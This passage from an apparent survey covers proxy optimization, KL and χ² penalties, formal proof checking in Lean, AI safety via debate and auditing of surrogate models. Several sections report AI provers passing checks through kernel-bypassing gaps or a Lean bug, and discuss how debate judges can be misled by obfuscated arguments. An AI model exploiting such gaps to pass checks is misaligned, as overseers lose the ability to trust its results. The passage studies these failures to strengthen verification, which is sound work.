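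The result is much better with light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. Independence is a strong assumption here, as it was for selection by a threshold.

Capping each score also prevents the failure, because no single output can then contribute an enormous reward. Capping only the average score doesn't prevent it, because once the average is near the cap, the policy can gain more by reducing its KL than by raising its score, and producing a few outputs with extreme errors keeps the average high with the least KL.

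The earlier finding that real reward models' scores looked mostly light-tailed suggests that this failure isn't common yet. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the effect of exploiting the highest-scoring string from their direct search. Using it in 1 percent of a chatbot's answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. The string was too unlikely, and its score too modest, to make the exploit worthwhile. A KL penalty would have worked against this exploit, but only because the search found no string with an extreme score.

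### Penalties that count rare events more heavily

In the table, χ² rises as KL falls. If errors have a standard deviation of σ, a search can raise their average by at most σ√χ², so raising it by 10 in this example requires a χ² of at least 133. This bound fails only if the errors' tails are so heavy that their variance is infinite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for Rényi divergences of order above 1, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²). With a fixed budget, the average reward stays bounded as long as the rewards' tails are somewhat lighter than those in the table.

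Laidlaw and colleagues built a training method on χ², which compares how often a new policy and a reference policy take each action in each state. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes the method and proposes a stricter version. Both versions assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues maximize the average proxy reward minus λ√χ². Here λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation means a larger penalty.

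Liu, Sun and Zheng instead consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let m be the new policy's average proxy reward. Its true reward then improves by at least

rm − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²).

We can see why by splitting the true reward into r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part contributes rm. The search can also change the remainder's average, and in the worst case lowers it. The part of the distribution shift that is proportional to the proxy accounts for m² of the χ² and doesn't affect this average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rest of the shift can change it by at most √(χ² − m²).

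We can apply the formula to Ma and Zhao's model with an R² of 0.995, which scores 999 of 1,000 candidates correctly but ranks a worthless one first. Half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, so choosing at random gives an average of 0.5. The correlation between score and value is about 0.998. Choosing the top-ranked candidate gives χ² = 999, and the formula guarantees an average value of only 0, which is what that candidate is worth. Choosing at random from the top 100 gives χ² = 9, and the formula guarantees an average of about 0.90, while the true average is 0.99.

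The formula applies only to policies that do what the reference policy does at least occasionally. A correlation measured under the reference policy provides no information about states that policy never visits, so the worst case there is unlimited. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' original method still visited such states, because the program that estimates the ratio P/Q had too little training. Training the program longer reduced these visits. In two of the test environments, it then found no such states, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

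Liu, Sun and Zheng tested both methods on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and a tomato-watering game, and on a language task where a model with 70 million parameters stood in for one with 8 billion. Their method had better worst-case results in these tests, as its objective would suggest, and its average true reward was competitive. But users have to supply r, and there is no established way to find it without measuring true rewards. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

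A search procedure can at least compute its own χ². *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies robot planners that sample many action sequences and weight them by a learned reward. The χ² grows as the weight concentrates on fewer sequences. The paper uses this to derive a threshold for not searching at all and a limit on how sharply the planner may favor high scores. The planner can check the limit from its own weights.

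### Stopping early

Developers can also let the search run freely and stop it before the true value falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites Karwowski and colleagues' *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning* (2023) among other works on limiting optimization. A geometric argument shows what information is needed to decide when to stop.

Suppose the true value and the proxy are both weighted sums of the same quantities. Each then has a direction in which it increases fastest. If the angle between these directions is at most θ, any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction also raises the true value. Early in a search, the agent can usually move straight along the proxy's direction. Later, limits force it to turn, and it should stop when it would have to move more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction.

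In the earlier example with true value x + 2y and proxy x, the angle is about 63°, so the agent should stop when it has to turn by more than 27°. It moves straight ahead until it reaches the resource limit at x = y = 10. From there it can raise x only by lowering y, which requires a 45° turn, so the rule stops it where the true value peaks.

Finding this point with the rule required knowing the angle. If the true value were x + y/2, the angle would be only 27°, and the agent should continue to x = 20, raising the true value from 15 to 20. A designer who knows only that the angle is at most 63° has to stop the agent where the true value is 15, and so misses this gain.

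### A limit on capable maximizers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how good a proxy would have to be to make restraint unnecessary. In its theorem, a designer writes a proxy reward for outcomes, and an agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. To keep the average true reward above a safety threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward. That minimum is a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, multiplied by 1/*a*, where *a* is the highest chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome.

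A simplified case from the paper shows where the factors come from. Suppose that one outcome in a million is safe, and that outcomes fall into a billion groups, only one of which will be achievable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy needs a good top choice in every group. Raising a top choice's chance of being safe from one in a million to one half takes about 9 bits per group, so a billion groups take about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes.

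That is a manageable amount, but the paper is about much larger amounts. For an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of them.

The result depends heavily on assuming that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's, so learning about one outcome doesn't help in judging another. Real graders work because similar outcomes tend to have similar value. A second version of the theorem groups outcomes into kinds, with the same reward within each kind, and a becomes the highest chance of reaching any one kind. The paper argues that this chance remains tiny, but only by assuming that nearly always either all outcomes of a kind are achievable or none are. This seems doubtful, because "the power stays on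 and nobody is hurt" describes a vast number of futures, and a capable agent could probably reach one of them in most circumstances. If its chance of doing so were one half, the same calculation would require only 18 bits.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of which outcomes are achievable. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to question this assumption of their own theorem. They point out that people have spent a long time improving the world, so its present state contains information about what they want. If outcomes close to the present are easier to reach, good outcomes are more achievable than the theorem assumes.

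Their second paper also changes the definition of catastrophe. The theorem compares an agent's performance with that of a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. Marklund and colleagues now consider that kind of comparison problematic because it isn't obvious what such an agent would achieve. They use two other reference points. The *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft world with randomly arranged blocks. An agent's performance is η-catastrophic if it loses at least a fraction η of the difference between the two values.

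In the paper's example of an agent on a grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 loses half the difference and is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline but loses only a tiny fraction of the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values. This definition makes "catastrophe" more precise, but the paper doesn't re-prove the information bound under it.

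The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose designer keeps correcting the proxy as the agent acts, or one that asks about outcomes it is unsure of. It also doesn't cover AI systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy unchanged, unless those systems act as if maximizing a fixed reward. It is best read as a warning about combining a fixed proxy with a very capable maximizer and little ability to generalize from one outcome to another.

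Under the paper's Goldilocks' law, for any information budget above zero, some proxy within that budget, with a strong enough KL penalty, lets the agent beat the best policy available without any knowledge of the world. This requires that some of the policies that look equally good beforehand may turn out to be better than others. The law holds because, when a search starts to favor policies with high proxy rewards, the true value initially changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true value under the base distribution. If the covariance is positive, a small amount of search helps, but the covariance doesn't determine where the gains end.

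### The errors that set the limit

The laboratory often can't determine from ordinary testing how much search its model can bear. The model described earlier, which overrates one worthless material in a thousand, will probably pass 100 random tests without an error, so the laboratory would set the same search limit for it as for a model without that flaw.

The model rates a few materials far above the rest, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether those materials are really that good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the effect of heavy optimization depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, and nobody can see that gap without measuring the goal.

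Every restraint depends on some of this missing information. To choose q for a quantilizer, the laboratory would have to know how often the base distribution causes serious harm. To rely on a KL budget, it would have to know how heavy the errors' tails are. It would also need the correlation for a χ² penalty and the angle for a stopping rule. Random tests can estimate a correlation, but rare, large errors can change it greatly, and the test sample may contain none of them.

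## When can a solution be checked more cheaply than it can be found?

The laboratory could ignore its model's hidden errors if it had a quick and reliable way to confirm each candidate the model proposed. Some problems, such as factoring large numbers, can be checked this way. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the two factors, which takes a computer a fraction of a millisecond.

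### Certificates and sound checks

To factor 8,051 by hand, you could divide it by each prime in turn until you reached 83, the 23rd prime. Someone given the factors 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The pair is a *certificate* for the claim that 8,051 isn't prime. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can answer all these questions quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe it can't.

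A check is *complete* if it accepts every true claim that comes with a proper certificate. It is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, whatever certificate comes with it. Multiplying the proposed factors is a sound check that a number is composite, because no two whole numbers above 1 multiply to a prime. No pair would pass for a prime even if a search tried a trillion pairs or a cheat knew exactly how the check works. Soundness holds for every possible candidate, including whichever one a search selects. The surrogate that overrates one material in 1,000 lacks this protection because its low error rate is only an average, and a search can select the materials it overrates.

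Some checks use random numbers and accept a small risk of error. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B. Repeating the calculation by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method in the 1970s that takes about three million. It picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. With twenty random lists, a wrong matrix passes less than once in a million attempts.

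That bound holds for every wrong matrix, provided that nobody can predict the lists. Someone who knew them in advance could build a wrong matrix that passes. A search that submits N wrong matrices also has up to an N in a million chance of getting at least one accepted. Using forty lists doubles the work and reduces that limit to N in a trillion.

### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof is also a certificate if someone writes out every step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that in the proof assistant Lean, a large program called the elaborator translates what a person or an AI writes into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. Users need to trust only the kernel, because a mistake anywhere else should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

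On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the work took about six weeks and the proof is 17,374,215 lines long in Lean. Alpöge acknowledges that it uses methods he doesn't fully understand. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another in just over three minutes.

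A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted that file, and two of them have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Because the exported file was inert, malicious code in the original files couldn't reach the checkers. For comparison, Xataka recounts that twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres and were "99 percent sure" at the end. A machine-checked version followed in 2014.

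The guarantee can fail if a proof bypasses the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. The proof used the command native_decide, which relies on the output of compiled code instead of having the kernel check the calculation. For one operation on text, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's logical definition gives an empty one. Accepting both results produces a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included the one that native_decide had added.

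A search can find such a gap without intent to cheat. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs credited to the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because of a bug in which one of Lean's commands could report success even though the kernel had not checked a finished theorem. The Riemann proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

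### Whether the statement says what people meant

The kernel verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question people had in mind. In November 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded that someone should first confirm that the statement was right. According to a comment quoted on Hacker News, Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Nobody noticed this until Aristotle solved the easier version within hours.

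Translating a problem into Lean can also introduce mistakes. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers can't go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Many of the other warnings may be false alarms, and some problems appear in several variants.

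A search for proofs tends to find the mis-stated problems because they are often easier to solve. Suppose 10 of 1,000 open problems are mis-stated. If a prover solves 8 of those 10 and 5 of the other 990, then 8 of its 13 valid proofs are of the wrong statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal statements, reports a similar pattern. When the maintainers inspect the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find, they mostly discover errors in the statements. They have fixed 291 errors so far and now use the provers partly to find more.

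AI review of the statements may not be enough. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three false statements that an AI agent missed in several rounds of its own checking. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts can read it closely. They did so for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's main mathematical library. The Lean and Mathlib communities copied the library's statement into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.

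Even when the formal result is right, people may misjudge what the kernel has checked. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, but the kernel's acceptance of that proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

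### Claims too long to check directly

Some claims have no certificate short enough for the person who has to decide. Suppose Alice says she knows the total of a table with 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. If Bob disputes her total, a debate can settle it:

1. Alice states a total for each half of the table, and the judge checks that the two add up to her overall total.
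2. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until one entry remains.
4. The judge looks up that entry. Alice wins if she was right about it.

If Alice's first total is wrong, at least one of her two half-totals is wrong, so a well-informed Bob can keep picking a wrong one until he reaches a wrong entry. If her total is right and she answers honestly, Bob can't find an error. The judge needs only 30 additions and one lookup.

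*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of contest for supervising AI systems. It showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP.

Without Bob, the judge could pick halves at random but would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry. An *interactive proof* uses algebra in place of Bob. Suppose the entries follow the formula g(x, y) = x + 3xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The entries are 0, 0, 1 and 4, which total 5, but a dishonest prover claims they total 7.

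The checker asks for the sum over both values of y, written as a formula in x. The true formula is 5x. The prover needs a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so it sends 7x. The checker then picks a random x, say 10, from a huge range. This commits the prover to 70, while the true value is 50. Two different lines meet at most once, so the lie survives this step only if the checker picks the one x where they agree. The checker repeats the step for y, then calculates g at the final random point without the prover's help.

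A false total passes less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts, whatever the prover does, when formulas of this kind have 30 variables and the verifier chooses from about 2 × 10¹⁸ numbers. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced this method, and Shamir then proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE. But the method requires an exact formula for the claim, and "this plan is safe" doesn't have one. Debate can work without such a formula, because it needs only a judge who can settle the small question left at the end.

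### Obfuscated arguments

Debate has a different weakness, which is that Bob may know a claim is false without being able to locate the error. In the example, he had to know which half of Alice's table was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice falsely claims a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ranges does. But to keep picking the right range he would have to factor the number, which he may not be able to do. Alice can defend her false claim without knowing where the factor is either.

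Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. The judge could run the primality test too, but many long arguments have no such shortcut. Accepting every argument in which Bob fails to locate a flaw will let false claims pass, but rejecting every argument that is too long to check will also reject true claims.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then has to choose one of the smaller claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches something the judge can check. A prover who has hidden a flaw without knowing where it is can't tell which probabilities are wrong and so can't gain by challenging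 them, which means the estimator doesn't need to locate the flaw.

The result assumes that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's. The guarantee that honest provers win also assumes that true claims have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A chain of 1,000 independent steps is not stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent raises the probability that the whole chain holds from 37 to 90 percent. When no stable argument exists, the protocol still discourages dishonesty, but an honest prover may be unable to establish a true claim. The theorem describes the two sides' behavior at equilibrium, which training may not reach. The judge also has to be right about the final small claims.

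### Checks that are usually right

Most everyday checks take little work but are unsound. A test suite runs a program on some inputs and misses bugs that appear only on others. An AI judge can overlook a mistake or accept a persuasive wrong answer. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much work such checks take on questions that require long web searches. The model GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 tool calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one. On easier questions, another model needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check one, so checking saved little. For GLM-4.5, about 560 extra calls spent on searching raised accuracy on the hard questions from 35.7 to 40.8 percent. About 100 extra calls spent on checking raised it to 45 percent, which still left more than half of the answers wrong.

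How far to trust an accepted answer depends on how common right answers were beforehand. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, β the probability that the check accepts a right one, and α the probability that it accepts a wrong one. By Bayes' rule,

wrong share of accepted answers = (1 − p)α / [pβ + (1 − p)α].

The table uses β = 90 percent.

| Right answers among candidates | Wrong share if α = 1% | Wrong share if α = 0.01% |
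|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 52% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 53% |

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses this in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α, which is 90 in the middle column. A second check with the same error rates multiplies them by 90 again, so if 1 percent of candidates are right, about 99 percent of those that pass both checks are right. This holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. If both miss the same kind of bug, the second adds nothing. α is also an average over the wrong answers that a particular source produces, so a search that learns what the check misses can push α toward 100 percent.

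Repeated attempts can do harm even when the search learns nothing from them. Suppose each program an AI model writes has a 50 percent chance of being right for half of all coding problems and no chance for the rest. The model submits programs until one passes a test suite that accepts 90 percent of right programs (β) and 1 percent of wrong ones (α). If it stops after five attempts, it gives right answers to 47 percent of all problems and wrong answers to 3 percent. If it stops after 100, it gives right answers to 49 percent and wrong answers to 32 percent. Nearly all the answers added after the fifth attempt are wrong, because most of the problems still without an accepted program are ones the model can't solve.

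Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this effect in *Inference Scaling fLaws* by giving language models coding problems with limited tests, then using more thorough tests to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these, so no number of attempts would bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts could be below ten. The models have since improved greatly, but the argument applies to any imperfect check.

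*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) applies the same formula to AI systems that accumulate discoveries. As a system uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer among its candidates. If the check's false-acceptance rate stays fixed, wrong results eventually enter the collection faster than new correct ones, which the paper calls the *contamination trap*. Suppose half of a system's candidates are wrong, one in 1,000 is a new discovery and the rest repeat known results. With β still 90 percent, keeping errors below a tenth of new entries requires a false-acceptance rate of at most 0.02 percent. If new discoveries become ten times rarer, the limit falls to 0.002 percent.

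### Keeping an expert at the end

An imperfect check does less damage if it only decides what an expert looks at. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the observation that losing a rare valid solution is worse than reviewing a few bad ones. They limit the share of valid solutions that the check may reject, written FNR, and then maximize the share of invalid ones that it rejects, written TNR. The number of solutions that experts review for each valid one they receive is

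1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)].

In the first stage of their method, an AI model divides a solution into parts and proposes possible errors in each. The second stage is to judge whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Judging a specific objection proved easier than judging a whole solution, which is also the idea behind debate.

On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, with each method limited to rejecting 5 percent of valid solutions, repeated voting by the same AI model rejected 38.4 percent of invalid ones. The new method rejected 70.4 percent, or 89.6 percent after extra training. If 1 percent of solutions are valid, experts would review about 65 solutions for each valid one with repeated voting, 32 with the new method, and 12 with the new method after extra training. Across the main tests, the new method without extra training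 cut reviews of invalid solutions by an average of 46 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the rejection thresholds on the same problems they used for testing. The tests also didn't include solutions optimized to get past this check.

Expert time is already scarce. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints written by AI. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company withdrew three the next day and revised 14 others. Nie and colleagues ran their method on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

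The same division of labor works for experiments, as in Sui and Tang's method, where the surrogate is used only to choose what to measure next. Ma and Zhao prove that every certified conclusion is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, however bad the surrogate is, provided that only real measurements are used to eliminate candidates, end the search or support the reported value. The guarantee no longer holds if the laboratory counts the surrogate's predictions as measurements, because wrong predictions can then be used as evidence that the surrogate is right.

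### Criteria without a short certificate

Checking a solution requires an exact claim and evidence that can settle it with an acceptable amount of work. Sometimes a small change to the claim means that no such evidence is available. One precise test can show that a material absorbs more than 80 units, but showing that it is the best of 1,000 materials requires ruling out the other 999. Claims that something doesn't exist are often hard to certify because they also require ruling out many possibilities. One working attack proves that a program is insecure, but proving it secure requires ruling out every attack, which even a million failed attempts can't do. A formal proof can rule out the kinds of attack covered by its specification, but other attacks may still work.

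In general, we know of no short, easily checked proof that a decision will turn out well in the long run. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, it was easy to check that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but only deaths over the following months showed that the drugs were harmful. Similarly, a company can verify today that a proposed policy fits its budget and breaks no listed rule, but not that customers will be better off in ten years.

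Nobody has written a formal statement of human values that a proof checker could use to verify a plan. If such a statement were wrong, a proof that a plan satisfies it could be valid but useless. Debate can reduce a broad question to narrower ones, but a person still has to answer the last of them, and a search may find the questions that people answer wrongly.

Decision-makers can still separate the parts of a problem that have certificates from the parts that don't. An engineer who receives an AI-designed bridge can check the load calculations soundly and let people judge whether the town needs a bridge. For the parts without certificates, any quick check is a surrogate with an unknown error rate, and learning that rate requires measuring the true criterion.

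## How many true measurements does it take to certify a surrogate?

The laboratory can learn how far to trust its model only by testing materials, and each test takes a week. The number of tests depends largely on what the laboratory wants to guarantee. A few hundred can be enough to guarantee that the champions won't fall far short of the model's predictions, but guaranteeing that they are nearly the best materials available can take thousands. These figures assume that the model and the source of candidates don't change after the audit.

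### Checking one comparison

Suppose the model ranks material A above material B, and the laboratory wants to confirm that B isn't better by more than the tolerance ε. Test results have normal errors with a standard deviation of σ. In fact A is better by Δ, though nobody knows this yet. Ma and Zhao consider any procedure that approves the ranking at least half the time in this situation, and with probability at most δ whenever B is better by more than ε. They find the minimum number of tests by imagining a second world that the procedure has to rule out:

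1. In the second world, A is worse than it really is by slightly more than Δ + ε, and nothing else differs. B now beats A by more than ε, so the procedure may approve with probability at most δ.
2. The model's scores are the same in both worlds, and so are the likely results of testing B. Only tests of A can tell the worlds apart, and each one contributes about (Δ + ε)²/2σ² nats of KL divergence.
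3. A procedure that approves at least half the time in one world and at most a fraction δ of the time in the other needs a total divergence of at least (1 − 2δ)²/2. It must therefore test A at least σ²(1 − 2δ)²/(Δ + ε)² times on average.
4. A third world, in which B is better than it really is, gives the same minimum for B.

The total number of tests is at least 2σ²(1 − 2δ)²/(Δ + ε)². With σ = 5 points, δ = 5 percent and no tolerance (ε = 0), confirming a lead of 1 point takes at least 41 tests, and confirming a lead of half a point takes at least 162. The number of tests needed to compare the two materials without a model grows in the same way, as σ²/Δ² times ln(1/δ).

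The model's scores can't show whether it is right about this pair, because they would be the same if it were wrong. Even a million correct rankings of other pairs are evidence about this one only if something connects them. An audit connects its test cases to later decisions by drawing them at random from the same source, so one set of tests can cover all those decisions.

### Random audits and champion audits

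Suppose the laboratory will use the model to choose from pools of N candidates. It wants a probability of at most ρ that the model over-predicts the champion by more than τ, and it accepts a probability δ that the audit approves a model that misses this target.

A *random audit* tests candidates drawn at random. Because any over-predicted candidate in a pool of N could be ranked first, the laboratory has to show that the model over-predicts no more than about a fraction ρ/N of all candidates. If the audit finds no errors, this takes about (N/ρ) ln(1/δ) tests, or about 30,000 for pools of 100, ρ = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent.

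In a champion audit, the laboratory draws whole pools, uses the model to choose a champion from each, and tests only the champions. Each test samples exactly the event the laboratory cares about, so about (1/ρ) ln(1/δ) tests without a failure are enough for certification. Here that is 300 tests, which would take one chemist about six years instead of nearly six centuries.

Better analysis of the random tests would not close this gap. If the model wrongly gives its highest scores to one candidate in 5,000, about 2 percent of pools will have an over-predicted champion, which is twice the limit. Random testing takes an average of 5,000 tests to find one of these candidates, while a champion audit tests one about every 50 rounds.

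Random audits can also reject models that are safe to use. One of Ma and Zhao's surrogates over-predicted 4.8 percent of candidates but never over-predicted a champion in pools of 100. A random audit would have approved it for ρ = 1 percent only if its error rate had been below 0.01 percent.

The fraction of candidates that a surrogate over-predicts may be almost no guide to how often it over-predicts its champion. Ma and Zhao trained ten surrogates by ridge regression, a simple linear method, and all ten over-predicted between 28 and 33 percent of candidates. In pools of 1,000, four of them chose an over-predicted champion more than 97 percent of the time, five did so less than 1 percent of the time, and one did so 13 percent of the time. On another task, the surrogate described earlier that never failed had over-predicted 24.7 percent of candidates, and the one that always failed had over-predicted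 25.2 percent.

Ma and Zhao also looked for warning signs that require no tests. Among 60 ridge surrogates, they could almost always recognize the bad ones because the champion's score was far above every value in the training data. In a random pair of one bad and one good surrogate, the bad one had the larger excess 99.6 percent of the time. The same sign didn't help among 60 surrogates built from decision trees, though only seven of those were bad. So a laboratory that doesn't know how its model goes wrong still has to test champions.

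### A floor under the champion's value

If the laboratory cares more about the true value of its champions than about over-prediction, it can draw 120 pools of 100 candidates, test the champion of each and take the twelfth-lowest result as a *value floor*. Ma and Zhao prove that, with at least 95 percent confidence, no more than 20 percent of future champions will fall below this floor.

To see why, take any level that 20 percent of champions fail to reach, so that about 24 of the 120 tested champions should fall short of it. The floor can exceed this level only if fewer than 12 fall short, which happens in well under 1 percent of audits. In general, the audit takes (2/ρ) ln(1/δ) tests and allows a failure rate of 4ρ. The 120 tests correspond to ρ = δ = 0.05, so the guarantee permits a 20 percent failure rate, which a reader who sees "ρ = 0.05" could easily miss.

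This method doesn't assume that the model is good. If the model is bad, the floor will be low, and the laboratory will learn that the model's top picks aren't very good. If the model never misranks two materials whose true values differ by more than ε, the floor will probably be within ε of the level that only the top 3 percent of candidates reach.

Noisy tests weaken the guarantee but don't require more rounds. If results have a standard deviation of 5 points, the laboratory can lower the floor by about 12 points and accept a failure rate of 25 percent. Testing each champion four times would halve that reduction.

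### Conformal prediction and selected candidates

Many laboratories already have test results for random candidates, and *conformal prediction* turns such results into a guarantee for any model. Suppose a laboratory has tested 120 random materials. It sorts the over-predictions from smallest to largest, takes the 97th, and subtracts it from the score of a new material. If the new material comes from the same source, its over-prediction is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so its true value will be above the resulting floor at least 80 percent of the time.

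The guarantee is for a random new material, and a champion isn't one. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) describe a case from *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) in which prediction sets for a drug-discovery dataset should have missed the truth 1 percent of the time, but missed it more than 30 percent of the time among the drugs that looked promising. Ma and Zhao compared a conformal floor with their champion audit in 16 settings, giving each 120 measurements and a permitted failure rate of 20 percent. The conformal floor failed for 12 to 23 percent of random candidates, as intended. It failed for 0 to 99 percent of champions, depending on the setting, while the audit's floor failed for 4 to 15 percent.

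Jin and Ren repair the method by using only the past results that are comparable with the selected material. They imagine swapping each tested material with the selected one, and keep the tested material if the selection rule would then have picked it. If the rule takes the K highest scores, they keep the tested materials that score above the cutoff. The selected material is exchangeable with the ones they keep, so the usual argument applies again. The repaired method also covers more complicated rules, such as choosing the best set of drugs within a budget.

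For a single champion, this leaves few usable results. A tested material counts only if it outscores the runner-up in the pool, and in pools of 100 about 2 percent of random materials do. Of 120 past tests, two or three would remain on average, but an 80 percent guarantee needs at least four. A laboratory with 5,000 past results would have about 100 left and could skip the champion audit. Ma and Zhao recommend Jin and Ren's method where its assumptions hold.

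A related method, *conformal selection*, helps a laboratory choose a shortlist of candidates that exceed a threshold. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the shortlist that falls below the threshold. Because this rate is an average, 10 percent could mean that out of ten shortlists, nine are perfect and one is entirely wrong. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore derives bounds on the share of errors in an individual shortlist.

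### Guaranteeing a nearly best choice

None of these guarantees limits regret, because testing the champion doesn't reveal what else was in the pool.

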